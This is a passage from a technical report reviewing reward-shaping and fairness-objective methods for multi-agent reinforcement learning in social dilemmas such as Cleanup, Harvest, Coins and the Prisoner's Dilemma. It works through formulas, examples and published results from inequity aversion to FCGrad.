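Inequity aversion makes the division matter. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the model in 1999 to explain why people in experiments turn down unequal outcomes or give money away. Hughes and colleagues adapted it for learning agents. In a game with a single round and *N* agents, agent *i* with reward *r<sub>i</sub>* trains on

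*r<sub>i</sub>* − *k*<sub>behind</sub>/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*r<sub>j</sub>* − *r<sub>i</sub>*, 0) − *k*<sub>ahead</sub>/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*r<sub>i</sub>* − *r<sub>j</sub>*, 0)

where the sums run over all the other agents *j*. The first sum adds up how far the agent is behind those with more, and the second how far it is ahead of those with less. Hughes and colleagues compare the two penalties to envy and guilt. They got their best results with *k*<sub>behind</sub> = 5 and *k*<sub>ahead</sub> = 0.05. For rewards of (12, 2, 1), these weights give the following penalties:

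| | Agent with 12 | Agent with 2 | Agent with 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shortfall | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Disadvantage penalty (× 5) | 0 | 25 | 30 |
| Average lead | 10.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Advantage penalty (× 0.05) | 0.525 | 0.025 | 0 |

The middle agent is 10 points behind one agent and not behind the other, so its average shortfall is 10/2 = 5. Its penalty of 25 is far larger than the 2 points it earned.

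The formula doesn't work directly in a game with many steps. If two agents each eat an apple, one at step 10 and the other at step 12, comparing their rewards step by step would show inequality twice, although they have eaten the same amount. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals that gradually forget old rewards. At each step, an agent's total shrinks by a fixed percentage and then increases by any new reward:

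*e<sub>t</sub>* = *c* × *e*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *r<sub>t</sub>*

The constant *c* is slightly below 1. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) sets it to 0.975, so an apple counts for about half as much after 27 steps. In Hughes and colleagues' experiments, every agent could see everyone's running total.

Smoothing also means that an agent is penalized repeatedly for the same inequality. Suppose an agent eats one apple while the others eat nothing, and *c* is 0.975. The advantage penalty starts at 0.05 and shrinks slightly at each step, adding up to about 2 points, twice the reward for the apple. This is why a weight as small as 0.05 can change behaviour.

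### Which penalty helped in which game

Hughes and colleagues tested the penalties in their five-agent versions of Cleanup and Harvest, where an agent could give up 1 point to make another lose 50.

| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage penalty | large improvement, but most of the group must have it | small improvement when all five agents have it |
| Disadvantage penalty | no improvement | large improvement, even when only one of five agents has it |

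With the advantage penalty in Cleanup, two of the five agents consistently cleaned large amounts of waste. Cleaning produces apples for the others, so an agent that is ahead can quickly reduce its penalty by cleaning. The same penalty is a much less useful signal in Harvest, where an agent needs to learn which apples to leave alone, and that depends on their constantly changing arrangement.

The disadvantage penalty works by leading agents to punish rivals who are ahead. If one rival's running total is 10 points higher, an agent in a group of five loses 5/4 × 10 = 12.5 points at every step. By fining the rival, the agent loses 1 point and removes the gap. In Harvest, the agents most likely to be ahead are those eating too much, so fines discourage overeating as it happens. In Cleanup, fining an agent for being ahead doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

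The method is wasteful, though. Harvest groups with the disadvantage penalty kept many more apples growing but lost huge amounts of reward to fines.

The two penalties also work under different starting conditions. An agent that defects is ahead of the cooperators, so its advantage penalty grows with their number, and cooperation becomes worthwhile only when enough others already cooperate. According to Hughes and colleagues, early learning produces several cooperators in Cleanup but defectors in Harvest. Punishment can start in Harvest because there are defectors to punish. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the need for many cooperators also makes advantage-averse agents easy to exploit.

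In a further test, delaying the penalties eliminated the benefits. The penalties therefore seem to help partly by giving agents an early signal of damage that would otherwise show up much later in their own reward.

Neither penalty specifies how an agent should reduce inequality. Hughes and colleagues showed this with three small games in which two agents collected apples in separate rooms and one could press a button. In one game, the button sent the agent's own remaining apples to the other room. Agents with the advantage penalty sometimes pressed it, while selfish agents never did. In another game, the button destroyed the apples in the richer agent's room, and agents with the disadvantage penalty pressed it even though they gained no apples.

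### Aiming for a ratio between own and others' reward

Social value orientation gives each agent a target instead of a penalty for any inequality. Psychologists use the term for a person's preferred division between themselves and others, and researchers have since put such orientations into prompts for language models. McKee and colleagues express the division as an angle:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

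An angle of 0° means that the agent gets everything, 45° that it gets as much as the others' average, and 90° that it gets nothing. For rewards of (12, 2, 1), the agents' angles are about 7°, 73° and 82°. Doubling all the rewards leaves the angles unchanged. Each agent then trains on

own reward − *s* × |target angle − θ|

where *s* sets how strongly the target counts. The rewards inside the angle are again smoothed over time.

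McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five for each episode. In some populations every agent had the same target, while in others the targets varied around an average, with a standard deviation between 5.6° and 11.3°. The games were Cleanup and a version of Harvest with apples in separate patches. The table shows mean group returns and equality scores.

| Target angles | Harvest return | Harvest equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
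|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The agents with a target of 45° shared Harvest's apples almost equally but earned little more than selfish ones. In Cleanup they earned almost nothing, so their equality scores there mean little.

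The groups of complete altruists earned much more reward but divided it very unequally. An agent with a target of 90° comes closest to its target when others get the apples, but some agents have to eat them. Most agents ended up doing the work, and a few specialised in eating. Training every agent to value others' rewards can therefore produce a less even division than training them all to be selfish.

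McKee and colleagues recommend mixed populations, partly because their median returns were higher than those of uniform populations, at 27.8 against 15.8 in Harvest and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of varying the targets, because the best mixed populations had an average target of 75° and no uniform population was tested at 75°. At 45°, where both kinds were tested, mixing the targets raised returns only slightly. A wider spread of targets was associated with higher median returns in Harvest when the average target was high, but the corresponding effect in Cleanup was not statistically significant.

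The uniform 45° groups may also have been at a disadvantage, because McKee and colleagues chose the strength *s* for each game by testing altruistic groups and then used that value for every target. A different strength might have suited the 45° agents better.

In two mixed populations that McKee and colleagues examined closely, agents with higher targets cleaned more of the river, left more of the last apples in a patch and kept further away from others while harvesting. They also tended to go to the river before the apples had run out. But agents generally behaved somewhat more selfishly than their targets implied. A follow-up, *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), studies mixed orientations as a way to give agents varied partners to practise with, which may help them deal with unfamiliar ones.

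### Evolving the intrinsic reward

In each of these methods, the designer must choose weights or targets, usually by trying many values. Wang and colleagues used evolution to set them instead. They gave each agent a policy network, which picks actions, and a tiny reward network, which turns the smoothed rewards of all five players into an intrinsic reward. The policy network learned during play, while the reward network changed only through random mutation and selection.

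Evolutionary theory predicts that altruistic rewards will not spread if agents meet at random and selection favours those with the most points, because selfish agents benefit from altruists. Wang and colleagues avoided this by having all five players in an episode use the same reward network. They selected policy networks by individual returns and reward networks by the whole group's return, so a reward network that made its users exploit each other would do badly. Groups trained this way overcame the dilemmas in both Cleanup and Harvest.

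As an alternative to sharing a reward network, researchers tried matching cooperative agents with each other so that defectors could not take advantage of them. Matching requires a reliable measure of how cooperative each agent is, which designers often don't have. Sharing a reward network avoids this requirement but assumes that one designer controls the rewards of every agent in the group.

### When equality rewards defection

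Inequity aversion and a 45° target both treat a gap between agents' rewards as a sign that someone is behaving badly. This makes sense if the agents are identical. Demir and colleagues use the two prisoners described earlier to show what can go wrong when they are not. The payoffs are years in prison, written as negative numbers, and the second prisoner is the one whose earlier conviction adds five years.

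| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| **First defects** | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

If both cooperate, the second prisoner serves five years more than the first. If the second prisoner defects, it serves one year less and the first serves two years more, so the gap shrinks to two years. A penalty for inequality therefore gives the second prisoner another reason to defect. With a disadvantage weight of 1, its trained reward is −6 − 5 = −11 for cooperating and −5 − 2 = −7 for defecting, so the benefit of defecting rises from 1 to 4.

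The 45° target also favors defecting, which moves the second prisoner's angle from about 9° to about 31°, closer to equality.

The penalty instead pushes the first prisoner toward cooperating. This prisoner always serves less time than the second, and defecting would widen that gap by three years. With an advantage weight above 1/3, cooperating is its best choice whatever the second prisoner does. If both prisoners are averse to inequality in this way, the result is (−3, −5), where the second exploits the first's cooperation and they serve eight years in total instead of seven.

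This problem comes from comparing the two prison sentences. A weighted sum of rewards avoids it while still taking the other prisoner's sentence into account. Defection by either prisoner adds a year to their combined sentence, and an altruism weight above 1/3 makes cooperation the best choice for both.

### Comparing agents within their own ranges

Demir and colleagues' main repair is the rescaling mentioned earlier, which places each agent's reward within its own range:

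rescaled reward = (reward − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The first prisoner's payoffs range from −3 to 0 and the second's from −8 to −5. Rescaling gives a symmetric game:

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | 0.67, 0.67 | 0, 1 |
| **First defects** | 1, 0 | 0.33, 0.33 |

If the second prisoner defects now, that creates a gap instead of reducing one. Demir and colleagues rescale rewards only for the comparison, so the prisoners still care about their actual sentences.

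Rescaling can remove the incentive to defect against a cooperator, but it does not guarantee that both prisoners will cooperate. If the first prisoner cooperates, the second still gains a year by defecting, so cooperating is the better choice only if its advantage weight is above 1. If the first defects, the second still does best by defecting too. The weights turn the dilemma into something like a Stag Hunt, where each prisoner cooperates if it expects the other to.

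In a longer game, nobody knows the ranges in advance, so Demir and colleagues use an agent's lowest and highest running totals so far. The rescaled totals always lie between 0 and 1, which also fixes a flaw in the angle. Without rescaling, an agent with 5 points whose rivals average −5 has the same −45° angle as an agent with −5 points whose rivals average 5, although their situations are opposite.

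The second change multiplies each agent's social term by a weight specific to that agent, to hold agents with more influence over the environment to a higher standard. In the inequity-aversion runs, Demir and colleagues gave agents that earn more per item a weight of 12 in Coins and 6 in Harvest, and agents that earn less a weight of 4 in both. They chose these weights separately for each environment and suggest that agents could learn them in future.

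The third change removes the need for every agent to know everyone's rewards at all times. Each agent keeps an estimate of how well each of the others is doing and records when it last updated that estimate. It gets the current rescaled total of any agent it can see, and for the rest it copies the most recent estimate held by any agent in view. This replaces a central record with local exchanges, but agents must still share accurate information about their rewards.

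### Results in Coins and Harvest

Demir and colleagues tested the three changes together in unequal versions of Coins and Harvest, with ten training runs for each condition. Low-reward agents earned 0.5 points per item and high-reward agents 1.5. Coins had one agent of each type and Harvest had five of each. The beam in Harvest knocked agents out of play instead of fining them.

Selfish agents in Coins picked up every coin they could, and their average returns fell to about zero. Ordinary inequity aversion produced some cooperation but worked less well for the high-reward agent. With Demir and colleagues' changes, both agents learned to collect only their own coins, and learned it faster. The 45° target improved little on selfish training until they added the changes. But it had done worse than inequity aversion even in the ordinary version of Coins, where rewards are equal, so unequal rewards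 don't fully explain its weakness.

It would be hard to correct the high-reward agent's behaviour by making it care about total reward. When it takes the low-reward agent's coin, it gains 1.5 points and the low-reward agent loses 1, for a joint gain of 0.5. The joint gain is the same if the low-reward agent picks up the coin itself, so a reason for the high-reward agent to leave the coin has to come from how the points are divided.

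In Harvest, ordinary inequity aversion, which was meant to reduce inequality, made the low-reward agents stop moving. They received heavy penalties because they were always falling behind, and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples.

The 45° target led to attacks instead. Both types of agent fired successful shots equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of play. Demir and colleagues infer that low-reward agents were singling them out, since knocking out a high-reward agent narrows the gap in rewards. With the three changes, the low-reward agents stayed active under inequity aversion, and the difference in time out of play disappeared under the 45° target.

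Demir and colleagues also tested agents that earned the same but had different abilities. In one version of Harvest, half the agents had a beam with a wider reach. Ordinary inequity aversion increased the differences between the two types in returns and time spent out of play, while the modified form of inequity aversion removed them.

These results are good evidence that comparing raw rewards can cause harm when agents are unequal, but weaker evidence for any one of the repairs. Demir and colleagues compared the original methods with the full package, so rescaling, individual weights and local estimates could each account for some of the improvement. The package also had extra weights that they could adjust for each game.

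### Disadvantages that rescaling hides

Rescaling counts sentences of one year and six years as equal. Whether that is fair depends on where the extra five years came from, which the formula doesn't take into account. If they are a just sentence for an earlier crime, there is no reason for the other prisoner to make up for them, but if they came from a biased court, the rescaled comparison hides an injustice.

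The same applies to the low-reward agents in Harvest. If all the agents eat the same number of apples, the high-reward agents earn three times as much, but rescaling can make the returns look perfectly equal. To earn equal returns, the low-reward agents would have to eat three apples for every one that the others eat. The average apple would then be worth 0.75 points instead of 1, reducing the total reward by a quarter. A designer might reasonably decide that this loss is too large, but the rescaled penalty does not account for the trade-off.

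Demir and colleagues compare their approach to progressive taxation, in which people with higher incomes pay a larger share. But a progressive tax responds to differences in actual income, which rescaling removes. The individual weights put more pressure on advantaged agents, but they still multiply the rescaled gap. An agent that is naturally three times as productive receives no penalty as long as all agents are at the same point in their own ranges.

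Longer games also pose a difficulty, because the ranges are supposed to reflect what each agent could achieve but are based on what it has achieved so far, which depends on how the others behave. Suppose that other agents keep chasing one agent away from the apples, so that its running total never goes above 4, while theirs reach 20. When it gets back to 4, its rescaled total is 1, the same as theirs at 20. The method would treat 4 as the most the agent could achieve, even though the others' mistreatment kept its total that low.

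Demir and colleagues' measurements show that behaviour can affect the ranges. In another version of Coins, whenever one agent took a coin of the wrong colour, only coins of its own colour appeared for the next 25 steps. That agent had a wider range of running totals than its partner. They attribute the difference to the partner defecting in response to that agent's defections. The ranges settled quickly during training, which makes the calculation stable but doesn't show that the ranges measure what the agents could have earned under fair treatment.

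## Training directly on a fairness objective

Reward shaping changes the reward each agent receives at each step, in the hope that the agents will end up dividing their final returns fairly. A designer can instead choose a measure of how fairly the agents divide their returns and train them to increase it. Xu and colleagues prefer this approach because shaped rewards often depend on the environment and respond to fairness at each moment rather than over the whole episode.

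In the simplest cases, which are not social dilemmas, an agent that takes too much doesn't reduce the total available, so the designer only has to worry about how to divide it. If one agent hogs a shared machine, for example, the others get nothing, but the machine does as much work as before.

### Rewarding agents for staying near the average

Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, train each agent on a reward that combines the group's earnings with the agent's own distance from the average:

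trained reward = (*ū* / *c*) / (ε + |*u* / *ū* − 1|)

Here *u* is the agent's average reward per step so far, *ū* is the mean of *u* over all agents, *c* is the most an agent can earn in one step, and ε = 0.1 prevents division by zero. The numerator grows as the group earns more, and the denominator grows as the agent's average reward moves away from the group mean in either direction.

In one of their tests, four agents share one resource, and whichever agent occupies it earns 1 point per step. If the resource is never idle, *ū* is 0.25, and an agent at the average gets a trained reward of 0.25/0.1 = 2.5. An agent with twice the average gets 0.25/1.1, or about 0.23, and so does an agent with nothing. An agent that is ahead therefore has a strong reason to let another agent use the resource. If the agents share equally but leave the resource idle half the time, each gets 1.25 instead of 2.5.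 Jiang and Lu argue that over unlimited time, agents that all maximise this reward will use the resource fully and share it equally.

A single policy has trouble learning this, because the right action in the same position depends on whether the agent is ahead or behind. Jiang and Lu's system, FEN, splits each agent into a controller and four sub-policies. The controller trains on the reward above and chooses which sub-policy acts every 25 or 50 steps. One sub-policy maximises the agent's own points. The other three are rewarded for producing situations in which the controller would be likely to select them, and for varying their actions. These rewards push them towards different behaviours. In a second test, these three learned to keep away from the items the agents were collecting. The controller mostly chose the points-maximising sub-policy when the agent was behind the average and one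 of the others when it was ahead.

The table gives results for the shared resource. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the agents' average rewards divided by their mean, so it is 0 when all agents have the same average reward.

| Training objective | Resource in use | Coefficient of variation | Worst-off agent | Best-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 96% | 1.57 | 0 | 0.88 |
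| Group average | 84% | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| Lowest return (maximin) | 47% | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Inequity aversion | 72% | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| FEN's reward, single policy | 57% | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| FEN | 90% | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

Agents trained to maximise the lowest return among them achieved only 0.07 on that measure, while agents trained with FEN achieved 0.18. The lowest return depends on what every agent does, so a single agent can learn little from it about the effect of its own actions. Designers have to consider how easily agents can learn from an objective as well as which outcome scores highest under it.

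FEN's fairness lowered resource use by 6 percentage points here, but it did not reduce output in Jiang and Lu's other two tests. In one, ten agents collect items and become larger and faster with each item, so early leaders pull further ahead. Selfish agents collected 791 items in total, with 202 going to one agent and 1 to another. FEN agents collected 830, and each got between 79 and 94. An agent reaches its maximum size and speed after at most 28 items, so an even division brought all ten to that maximum. In the other test, each finished product needs one part from each of five agents. FEN agents made 48 products, compared with 23 for the best alternative, but the task itself rewards evenness because unmatched parts are useless.

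### Training on a welfare function

Zimmer and colleagues object that FEN implicitly assumes all agents have equal access to the resource, and that a low coefficient of variation doesn't guarantee efficiency. They train agents directly to maximise a welfare function of the expected returns, using either the generalised Gini function or alpha-fairness.

The learning rule follows from the chain rule in calculus. Each agent adjusts its policy to increase a weighted sum of all agents' returns, where each return's weight is how much the welfare score would rise if that return increased by one point. The weights change during training as different agents fall behind. Zimmer and colleagues used a Gini function, whose weights halve with each step up the ranking from worst-off to best-off, and alpha-fairness with α = 0.9. If three agents have returns of 12, 2 and 1, an extra point for the worst-off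 agent counts four times as much as one for the best-off under the Gini function, and about nine times as much under alpha-fairness.

Applying this rule to an ordinary policy network worked poorly. An agent receives mixed signals about its own performance and the others', and it can forget useful skills while trying to respond to both. Zimmer and colleagues therefore give each agent two networks. A self-oriented network learns only from the agent's own returns and recommends actions. A team-oriented network takes this recommendation and the neighbours' estimated returns as input, and learns from the welfare function. If the agent is behind its neighbours, the team-oriented network can copy the recommendation.

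At the start of training, the self-oriented network controls every agent. Its share of control then falls steadily to zero by the halfway point, so the agents practise acting selfishly before they practise acting fairly. In the item-collecting game from Jiang and Lu's study, agents trained this way needed less data than agents whose self-oriented network was fully trained before training of the other network began. The two-part network also beat the ordinary one on total items, evenness and the number collected by the worst-off agent. With the Gini function, it did better than FEN on both total and evenness. With alpha-fairness, it could beat FEN on the total and on the worst-off agent's items, but not on the coefficient of variation.

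The welfare function can cover users instead of agents, which matters in the traffic test. Nine agents control the lights at a 3 × 3 grid of junctions, and each agent's reward is the negative of the waiting time at its junction. Some junctions naturally get more traffic, so access is unequal. Agents that each minimised their own junction's waiting time did worse overall than a fixed schedule, because traffic that one light lets through ends up at the next. The two-part networks with the Gini function had the lowest waiting times, while FEN's training diverged. The negative rewards ruled out using alpha-fairness directly, because of the weakness of logarithms and powers described earlier.

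Zimmer and colleagues prove that, under assumptions that include concavity, training brings the welfare score within a bounded distance of its optimum. With neural networks, the result applies only to a local optimum. Part of this distance comes from ignoring how one agent's actions affect the others, and they acknowledge that this part can be too large to neglect when agents depend on each other. Their formulation also assumes that each user's return depends on a single agent, and they leave users who depend on several agents to future work. This excludes Cleanup, where how many apples an agent eats depends on whether others have cleaned the river.

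### Symmetric policies and fair assignments

A designer can also restrict the policies. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) studied pursuers that chase a target together. It found that a shared team reward was necessary for sophisticated coordination, but that teams trained with this reward learned strategies that skewed captures towards one agent.

His remedy is to make the team's policy equivariant, which means that if two pursuers swap positions, their actions swap too. No pursuer can then always be the one that drives the target towards a teammate. Teams with this constraint spread captures evenly. A softer version penalizes departures from symmetry instead of forbidding them.

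A symmetric policy gives identical agents equal chances, but it doesn't make them share within an episode or help an agent that is slower than its teammates. In Jiang and Lu's shared-resource test, all the agents used the same network, so two agents that swapped places would also have swapped behaviour. Under selfish training, the best-off agent still had the resource 88% of the time and the worst-off never had it, because whichever agent got there first kept it.

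Aloor, Nayak and colleagues (2024) build fairness into how they assign goals to agents, each of which must reach a different goal. During training, the researchers assign goals to minimise the longest distance that any agent must travel, and an additional reward encourages fairness along the way. Suppose one assignment sends two agents 1 km and 6 km, and swapping their goals would send each 4 km. Under this rule, the agents would get the swapped goals, even though this adds 1 km to the total distance.

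The model trained on fair assignments was on average 21% fairer and 7% less efficient than one trained on the assignments with the shortest total distance. It was 5% fairer and 14% more efficient than one trained on random assignments. Fairness here is one divided by the coefficient of variation of the distances, so a 21% gain corresponds to a coefficient about 17% lower. The agents learned to follow fair assignments using only local observations. The 7% loss in efficiency seems modest, but the training didn't have to overcome any tendency among the agents to leave work to others.

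### How logarithms change the Prisoner's Dilemma

Xu and colleagues apply a fairness objective to social dilemmas. Each agent maximises the logarithm of its own expected return *V* plus an altruism weight *w* times the logarithms of the others':

log *V<sub>i</sub>* + *w* × Σ log *V<sub>j</sub>*

where the sum runs over all the other agents. At *w* = 0 the agent is selfish, and at *w* = 1 every agent maximises proportional fairness for the whole group. The agent's own term always has a weight of 1, so equal concern is *w* = 1 here, not 0.5 as in Peysakhovich and Lerer's formula.

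In a two-player game, suppose that the partner cooperates. Cooperating then gives an agent (1 + *w*) log *R*, and defecting gives log *T* + *w* log *S*. Cooperating is at least as good if

*w* ≥ (log *T* − log *R*) / (log *R* − log *S*)

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *S* = 1, the threshold is about 0.47. If the agent added up plain payoffs instead, the threshold would be (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*) = 1. The logarithm lowers it because logarithms depend on proportional changes. Defecting changes both payoffs by two points, but raising the agent's from 3 to 5 adds 0.51 to its logarithm, while lowering the partner's from 3 to 1 subtracts 1.10. The logarithmic formula gives 0.26 for the version of Chicken used earlier. In Stag Hunt the threshold is zero, since defecting against a cooperator brings no gain.

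This threshold makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but mutual defection can be one too. The table applies the log objective to the Prisoner's Dilemma from the start of the report.

| Agent's choice, partner's choice | Points (agent, partner) | *w* = 0 | *w* = 0.6 | *w* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 1.10 | 1.76 | 1.98 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5, 1 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
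| Cooperate, defect | 1, 5 | 0 | 0.97 | 1.29 |
| Defect, defect | 2, 2 | 0.69 | 1.11 | 1.25 |

At *w* = 0.6, an agent does best by copying its partner, so the game has become a Stag Hunt, and two agents that start out defecting could keep defecting. *w* must be above about 0.76 for cooperating to be better whatever the partner does. At intermediate weights, a linear sum of payoffs instead turned the same game into Chicken. The results differ because an agent left with the sucker payoff of 1 has lost half of what it could have had by defecting, and the logarithm gives that loss a lot of weight.

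The threshold also depends on where the payoffs start. Adding the same amount to every payoff leaves the differences between them unchanged, and it makes no difference to the linear threshold, but it changes the log threshold considerably:

| Amount added to every payoff | *T*, *R*, *S* | Log threshold |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 4.1, 2.1, 0.1 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 5, 3, 1 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 15, 13, 11 | 0.86 |

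As the added amount grows, the log threshold approaches the linear value of 1. As *S* approaches zero, so does the threshold, because the agent treats leaving its partner with almost nothing as a nearly unlimited loss. A designer could therefore make a game look easy or hard to solve just by changing the zero point. Xu and colleagues' proposal to subtract the lowest possible payoff doesn't solve this problem, since the lowest payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma is *S*, which would become zero.

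### Learning from percentage gains

To use the log objective in longer games, Xu and colleagues derive a policy gradient, which tells each agent how to change its policy to raise its objective. Ordinary policy gradients make an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. The measure of "better than expected" is called the advantage, and it has nothing to do with the advantage penalty in inequity aversion. In the log version, agent *i* weighs its action at each step by

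*A<sub>i</sub>* / *V<sub>i</sub>* + *w* × Σ *A<sub>j</sub>* / *V<sub>j</sub>*

where *A<sub>j</sub>* is the action's advantage for agent *j*, and *V<sub>j</sub>* is agent *j*'s expected return from the start of the episode. The division comes from the derivative of the logarithm, which is 1/*V*. It turns every gain or loss into a fraction of what that agent expected to earn.

Suppose that an agent loses 1 point by cleaning the river and gives 1 point to each of two others. The cleaner expects a return of 10, the others expect 4 and 20, and *w* is 0.5. Without dividing each effect by the affected agent's expected return, the effects cancel out (−1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0). With the division, the total is −1/10 + 0.5 × (1/4 + 1/20) = 0.05, so the agent becomes slightly more likely to clean, mainly because cleaning helps the agent with the lowest expected return. If both others expected 20, the total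 would be −0.05 and the agent would become less likely to clean.

When *w* is 1, these weights are the same as those from Zimmer and colleagues' rule for alpha-fairness with α = 1. Xu and colleagues add the adjustable altruism weight and measure fairness separately for each starting state. An agent that always does badly when it starts near the river counts as badly off in those episodes, even if it starts near the apples just as often. Averaging its returns across starting positions could hide that disadvantage.

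The division also causes problems when an agent's expected return is close to zero, because tiny changes in that return then dominate everyone's learning. A negative estimate is worse, since it would reverse the sign and make the others learn to harm that agent. The theory avoids this by assuming that all rewards are positive, but a neural network's estimate of a return can still mistakenly fall below zero.

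### Proportional fairness in Cleanup

Xu and colleagues tested the method in Cleanup with seven agents, each with its own networks. They compared proportional fairness at *w* = 1 with the utilitarian objective.

| | Proportional fairness | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|
| Apples eaten per episode by the end of training | about 120 | about 40 |
| Division | all seven agents ate similar amounts | two agents ate, while the rest cleaned or did nothing |
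| Gini coefficient | low | near 0.8 |

The most surprising result is that the fair group's total return was three times that of the utilitarian agents, which were trained to maximise exactly that total. This means the utilitarian agents learned badly. It doesn't count against the utilitarian standard, which would itself rank the fair group's outcome higher. Xu and colleagues attribute the poor learning to the credit-assignment problem, which they think trapped the agents in specialised roles. Dividing by expected returns reduces the influence of agents that are already doing well.

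Proportional fairness worked even better with less altruism. Xu and colleagues built one version of their method on PPO, a standard learning algorithm that limits how far a policy can change in one update, and another on A2C, a simpler standard algorithm. The PPO version did best at *w* = 0.7 and worst at *w* = 1, in both total apples and evenness. At *w* = 0.2, the agents collected fewer apples than at 0.7 because they had too little reason to clean. The A2C version did best at 0.5, but its results varied so much during training that Xu and colleagues call them difficult to interpret.

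Giving others' rewards an intermediate weight can also help when the objective doesn't use logarithms. In the SocialJax results at the start of the report, Cleanup agents that counted others' rewards at half weight earned nearly twice as much as agents that shared a group reward. Xu and colleagues compared the utilitarian and proportional fairness objectives in depth only at full altruism, where the utilitarian one is likely to be weak. A comparison with a utilitarian group at *w* = 0.5 would have been a harder test, and it would have shown how much of the improvement comes from proportional fairness.

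The set-up also limits the result. Episodes lasted only 100 steps, which Xu and colleagues chose so that starting positions would matter. Apples grew back fast enough that seven agents put little pressure on the supply, so the researchers suggest testing more agents with slower regrowth. They also suggest using stronger learning algorithms for the utilitarian comparison.

Xu and colleagues have not proved that their algorithms converge to any equilibrium. PPO is based on a theorem about steady improvement, and they have also not shown that this theorem still holds when their fairness-weighted advantage replaces the usual one.

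### Removing the part of an update that does harm

*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) keeps the agent's own return and the group's average return as separate objectives. Its method, FCGrad, calculates a gradient for each, which is the direction of policy change that raises that objective fastest. The two gradients conflict when their inner product is negative, meaning that following one would lower the other objective.

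If the two gradients don't conflict, FCGrad takes a weighted sum of them. If they do, it follows the gradient of whichever objective is lower, after removing the part that would harm the other. So an agent that earns less than the group's average is trained to raise its own return without lowering the average, and an agent that earns more is trained to raise the average without lowering its own return.

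A policy with two adjustable numbers is enough to show the calculation. Suppose that the agent's own gradient is *g*<sub>own</sub> = (1, 0) and the group's is *g*<sub>group</sub> = (−2, 2). Their inner product is 1 × (−2) + 0 × 2 = −2, so they conflict. If the agent is below the average, FCGrad updates the policy in the direction

*g*<sub>own</sub> − (*g*<sub>own</sub> · *g*<sub>group</sub> / |*g*<sub>group</sub>|²) × *g*<sub>group</sub> = (1, 0) + (2/8) × (−2, 2) = (0.5, 0.5)

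The inner product of an update with each gradient gives the rate at which that objective changes:

| Update | Direction | Agent's own return | Group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own gradient | (1, 0) | +1 | −2 |
| Group gradient | (−2, 2) | −2 | +8 |
| Average of the two | (−0.5, 1) | −0.5 | +3 |
| FCGrad, agent below the average | (0.5, 0.5) | +0.5 | 0 |
| FCGrad, agent above the average | (0, 2) | 0 | +4 |

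Averaging the two gradients would make the agent worse off even if it were already behind. Each of FCGrad's two updates helps one objective and leaves the other unchanged.

According to Kim and Sycara's first theorem, neither the agent's return nor the group's average ever falls if the steps are small enough. This is slightly too strong. An objective whose rate of change is zero at a point can still curve downwards, so an actual step may lower it a little. The proof also changes only one agent's policy and keeps the others fixed. When all agents learn at once, one agent's update protects its own return and the group's average but can still reduce another agent's return.

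The method can also get stuck if the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, because removing the harmful part then leaves nothing. This happens in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma if each agent's policy is just its probability of cooperating. Unless the partner is certain to cooperate, raising that probability increases the average payoff but lowers the agent's own, so FCGrad agents would stay where they started. Exact opposition is much less likely in a network with thousands of parameters, where there are usually other directions to move in.

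### Equal returns and what they cost

According to the second theorem, the gap between an agent's return and the group's average shrinks to zero. If this holds for every agent, all of them end up with equal returns. The theorem assumes that as long as a gap remains, the two gradients will eventually conflict again. Only updates made during a conflict reliably narrow the gap, because they raise the lower objective and leave the other unchanged.

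One of Kim and Sycara's test games shows how this assumption can fail. Unfair Coins follows the rules of Coins, except that 15 out of 16 coins are green. To even out the returns, the red agent has to take some green coins. Each one earns it 1 point, but the green agent misses out on that point and loses 2 more, so the joint total ends up 2 points lower than if the green agent had taken the coin. For every 32 coins, assuming that the agents collect all of them and the green agent never takes a red one, the possible outcomes include these:

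| Green coins taken by the red agent | Green agent's return | Red agent's return | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 2 | **32** | 60 |
| 4 | 18 | 6 | 24 | **108** |
| 7 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 81 |

Suppose the agents have already learned to take only their own colours. The second theorem predicts equal returns, but moving from (30, 2) to (9, 9) would cut the average from 16 to 9, which the first theorem rules out. Both theorems can be true only because the assumption fails here. The group's average is at its maximum, so its gradient is zero and cannot conflict with another gradient, and the gap in returns would remain. Kim and Sycara acknowledge that conflicts may not recur in practice, and that the weighting used when there is no conflict can affect whether they do.

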